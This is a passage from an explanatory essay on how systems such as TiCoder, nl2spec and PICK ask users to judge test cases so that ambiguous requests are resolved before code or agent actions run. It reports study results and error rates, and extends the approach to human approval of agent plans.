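TiCoder applies a similar idea to ordinary programs. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

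min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, and one that all five pass scores 0. An even split is useful because either answer from the user removes a good share of the programs. For example, if a user asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", TiCoder could ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user meant exactly two sequences, the answer is no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts "aa_bb_cc".

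Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each programmer did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to decide which of the model's five programs, if any, was correct.

| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 s |
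| Asks whether two tests are right, then removes programs | 84% | 284 s |
| Asks for the output of two tests, then removes programs | 64% | 254 s |

Only the rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder. The study was small, with each percentage based on about 15 attempts. The researchers had also already checked that each test would catch one or two faulty programs, but a test generated during real work may not catch any.

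One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with a proposed answer of 3. A yes-or-no question is easier, but part of the improvement may come from people accepting a proposed answer that happens to be right. This can't explain all of the improvement, because both proposed answers in the underscore task were wrong and everyone who judged them noticed.

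### Showing which words produced which part

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) translates a sentence into temporal logic and shows the user the formula and which phrase produced each part of it. For instance, it pairs "do not hold at the same time" with !(g0 & g1), where "!" means "not" and "&" means "and". The user can correct, add or delete a pair, and the model then translates the sentence again.

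Such a display might show the manager "old" paired with "unchanged for 90 days" and "test files" paired with "name begins with 'test'". She could see at once that the model had invented the 90-day limit, and which part to change. PICK would reveal this only with a case close to that limit.

The display helps less if the user misunderstands the logic. Someone who thinks "until" means that the red light must go off when the blue light comes on will see the word "until" paired with the operator for "until" and find nothing wrong. A case in which both lights are on would reveal the misunderstanding. The pairs also can't show anything that no phrase mentions, such as the testimonials.

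Some checking is necessary. Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate, and the better of the two models they used translated 44.4 percent of the 36 sentences correctly before anyone intervened. Both models are now old, but some of the sentences were ambiguous, and even a better model can't resolve those without asking. For example, "a holds until b holds or always a holds" changes meaning depending on where the reader puts the brackets.

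### When all the candidates share a mistake

If every candidate would delete the boiler certificate, comparing them will not produce a question about it. This is a serious problem when one model writes all the candidates, because it may read the request the same way every time.

Work by Richter and Papadakis, cited in Mitsui's *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), found that on 18 to 32 percent of the tasks in one programming benchmark, models repeatedly settled on a single wrong interpretation. *BeSpec* (2026) suggests that shared misreadings may also explain why, with one model, taking the most popular of 20 candidate programs did about a quarter worse than revising the specification.

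Mitsui's remedy is to name the open question before looking for a case. A model lists the points that the request leaves undecided, such as whether a function should count from zero or from one. For each point, it writes two programs intended to differ only there and keeps an input only if the programs give different results. In tests with two models on 40 tasks, this produced such an input for 92.5 percent of the tasks. The finished record, including the chosen answer, identified the intended decision in 85 percent of the tasks with one model and 90 percent with the other.

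It is hard to tell which open points are worth asking the approver about. In 30 reviews of requirements, a model found the important open point every time, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17 percent of the points it listed concerned the important one. An approver who had to settle all seven for every request would soon stop reading them carefully.

Known human mistakes are another source of candidates. *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". One formula for this sentence requires the motor to stop on arrival, and another doesn't. Generating both on purpose ensures that the user gets a question about a robot that arrives with its motor still running.

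### Why it helps to end with nothing

When a user eliminates every candidate specification, this reveals a problem before anyone acts on a bad one. A user choosing from a list can easily settle for the closest option instead.

This signal depends on asking more questions than the minimum. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) shows that separating *N* different candidates takes at least log₂ *N* cases and never more than *N* − 1. In one example, a faulty rule could let an ordinary employee hold a key to a secure laboratory. Four repairs all keep employees out, but one does so by giving employees no keys at all. Two cases are enough to separate the four.

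Two yes-or-no answers have four possible patterns, and each pattern fits exactly one of the four candidate repairs. The process therefore always selects a candidate, even if the user wanted none of the four. With three cases there are eight patterns, and four of them fit no candidate. In general, if a single contradiction rules out a candidate, random answers to *k* cases would match one of *N* candidates with probability *N*/2ᵏ, which is 12.5 percent for four candidates and five cases. An extra question can therefore be useful even when the earlier answers have already picked out one candidate, because it can show that no candidate fits.

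An empty result doesn't show whether the right specification was missing, the user misjudged a case, or the user had no consistent wish. PICK displays all the past answers together so that the user can correct a mistake. If the user rewrites the request instead, PICK keeps the old answers and applies them to the new candidates. A false alarm gives an approver some extra work, but choosing the wrong specification could lead to lost files.

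Cunha and Macedo generate all the cases in advance, so that an expert can answer them in one sitting. With 28 candidates, the faster of their two methods typically needed 14 cases. Different people could also answer different cases. For example, the manager could send the question about testimonials to the sales team, who have a better claim to decide it.

### Wrong answers and unsuitable languages

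Every misjudged case in PICK counts as a vote against the right candidate. Suppose a user has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging each case. If a single vote against were enough to eliminate a candidate, the right one would have a 34 percent chance of being eliminated after four cases and 75 percent after 13. With PICK's threshold of two votes, the chances are 5 and 38 percent. Extra questions make it easier to detect that no candidate is right, but they also make the user more likely to eliminate the right one by mistake when it is there.

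Prasad and colleagues set the threshold at two after early trials in which many people eliminated every candidate. In TiCoder, by contrast, one wrong answer is enough to remove all the correct programs. Studies with simulated users don't reveal this problem. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), for example, software that already had the correct specification chose between the candidates.

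PICK also needs a language in which a computer can find where two specifications differ and produce an example. Regular expressions and temporal logic allow this, and access policies do too if the software limits the number of people and files it considers. For general database queries, no algorithm can always decide whether one query's results include another's. A query's result is also hard to interpret without seeing the database. Prasad and colleagues note that users of a similar system for queries had trouble judging results that involved calculations, even on small databases.

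No general method can compute all the differences between ordinary programs, so TiCoder runs the candidate programs on whatever tests the model has suggested. This can waste a question to the user. In one example, TiCoder gave its top score to a test with an empty list, which eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed on. The correct behaviour for an empty list was undefined, so the user's answer ruled out none of the programs.

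### Cases for a long agent task

An access request is easy to judge because it has only a few parts, such as who wants to do what to which file. A case involving an agent could be a whole course of action with 40 steps. The manager's rejection doesn't show which step she disliked, and she may accept the case because she missed a step she would have objected to.

A better case would show two courses of action that are the same up to a point. For example, the agent might delete the leftovers in both but empty the recycle bin in only one. The screen could summarise the shared steps in one line, and her answer would apply to the one difference. PICK already shows cases in pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice more when they compare similar examples, although some of its pairs differ in more than one feature.

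Somebody would also have to build a way to find these differences. A system could run two candidate plans on a copy of the drive and compare the results. That would reveal some differences but couldn't rule out others. The copy would also have to behave like the real drive. If the copy has a recycle bin and the real drive has none, the manager would be judging a consequence that won't happen.

A case must also show the effects of earlier steps. For the harmless-looking request to send "report.csv", a useful case would be "the agent copies every invoice row into a file and sends it to the auditor", even though copying and sending are separate actions.

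Judging such cases would take longer than judging a file name. At two minutes each, 13 cases would take 26 minutes, which is too long for one clean-up but may be reasonable for rules that will govern an agent for a year. Access rights are the easiest place to start, because software can already compare the kind of policies that control some agents' tools.

Storing the answers would let each one be used more than once. Mitsui keeps each answer as a test for later programs, and an agent's system could likewise check every new rule against the manager's earlier decisions. But people change their minds. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out, and an approval given in March is weak evidence about files that a colleague adds in June.
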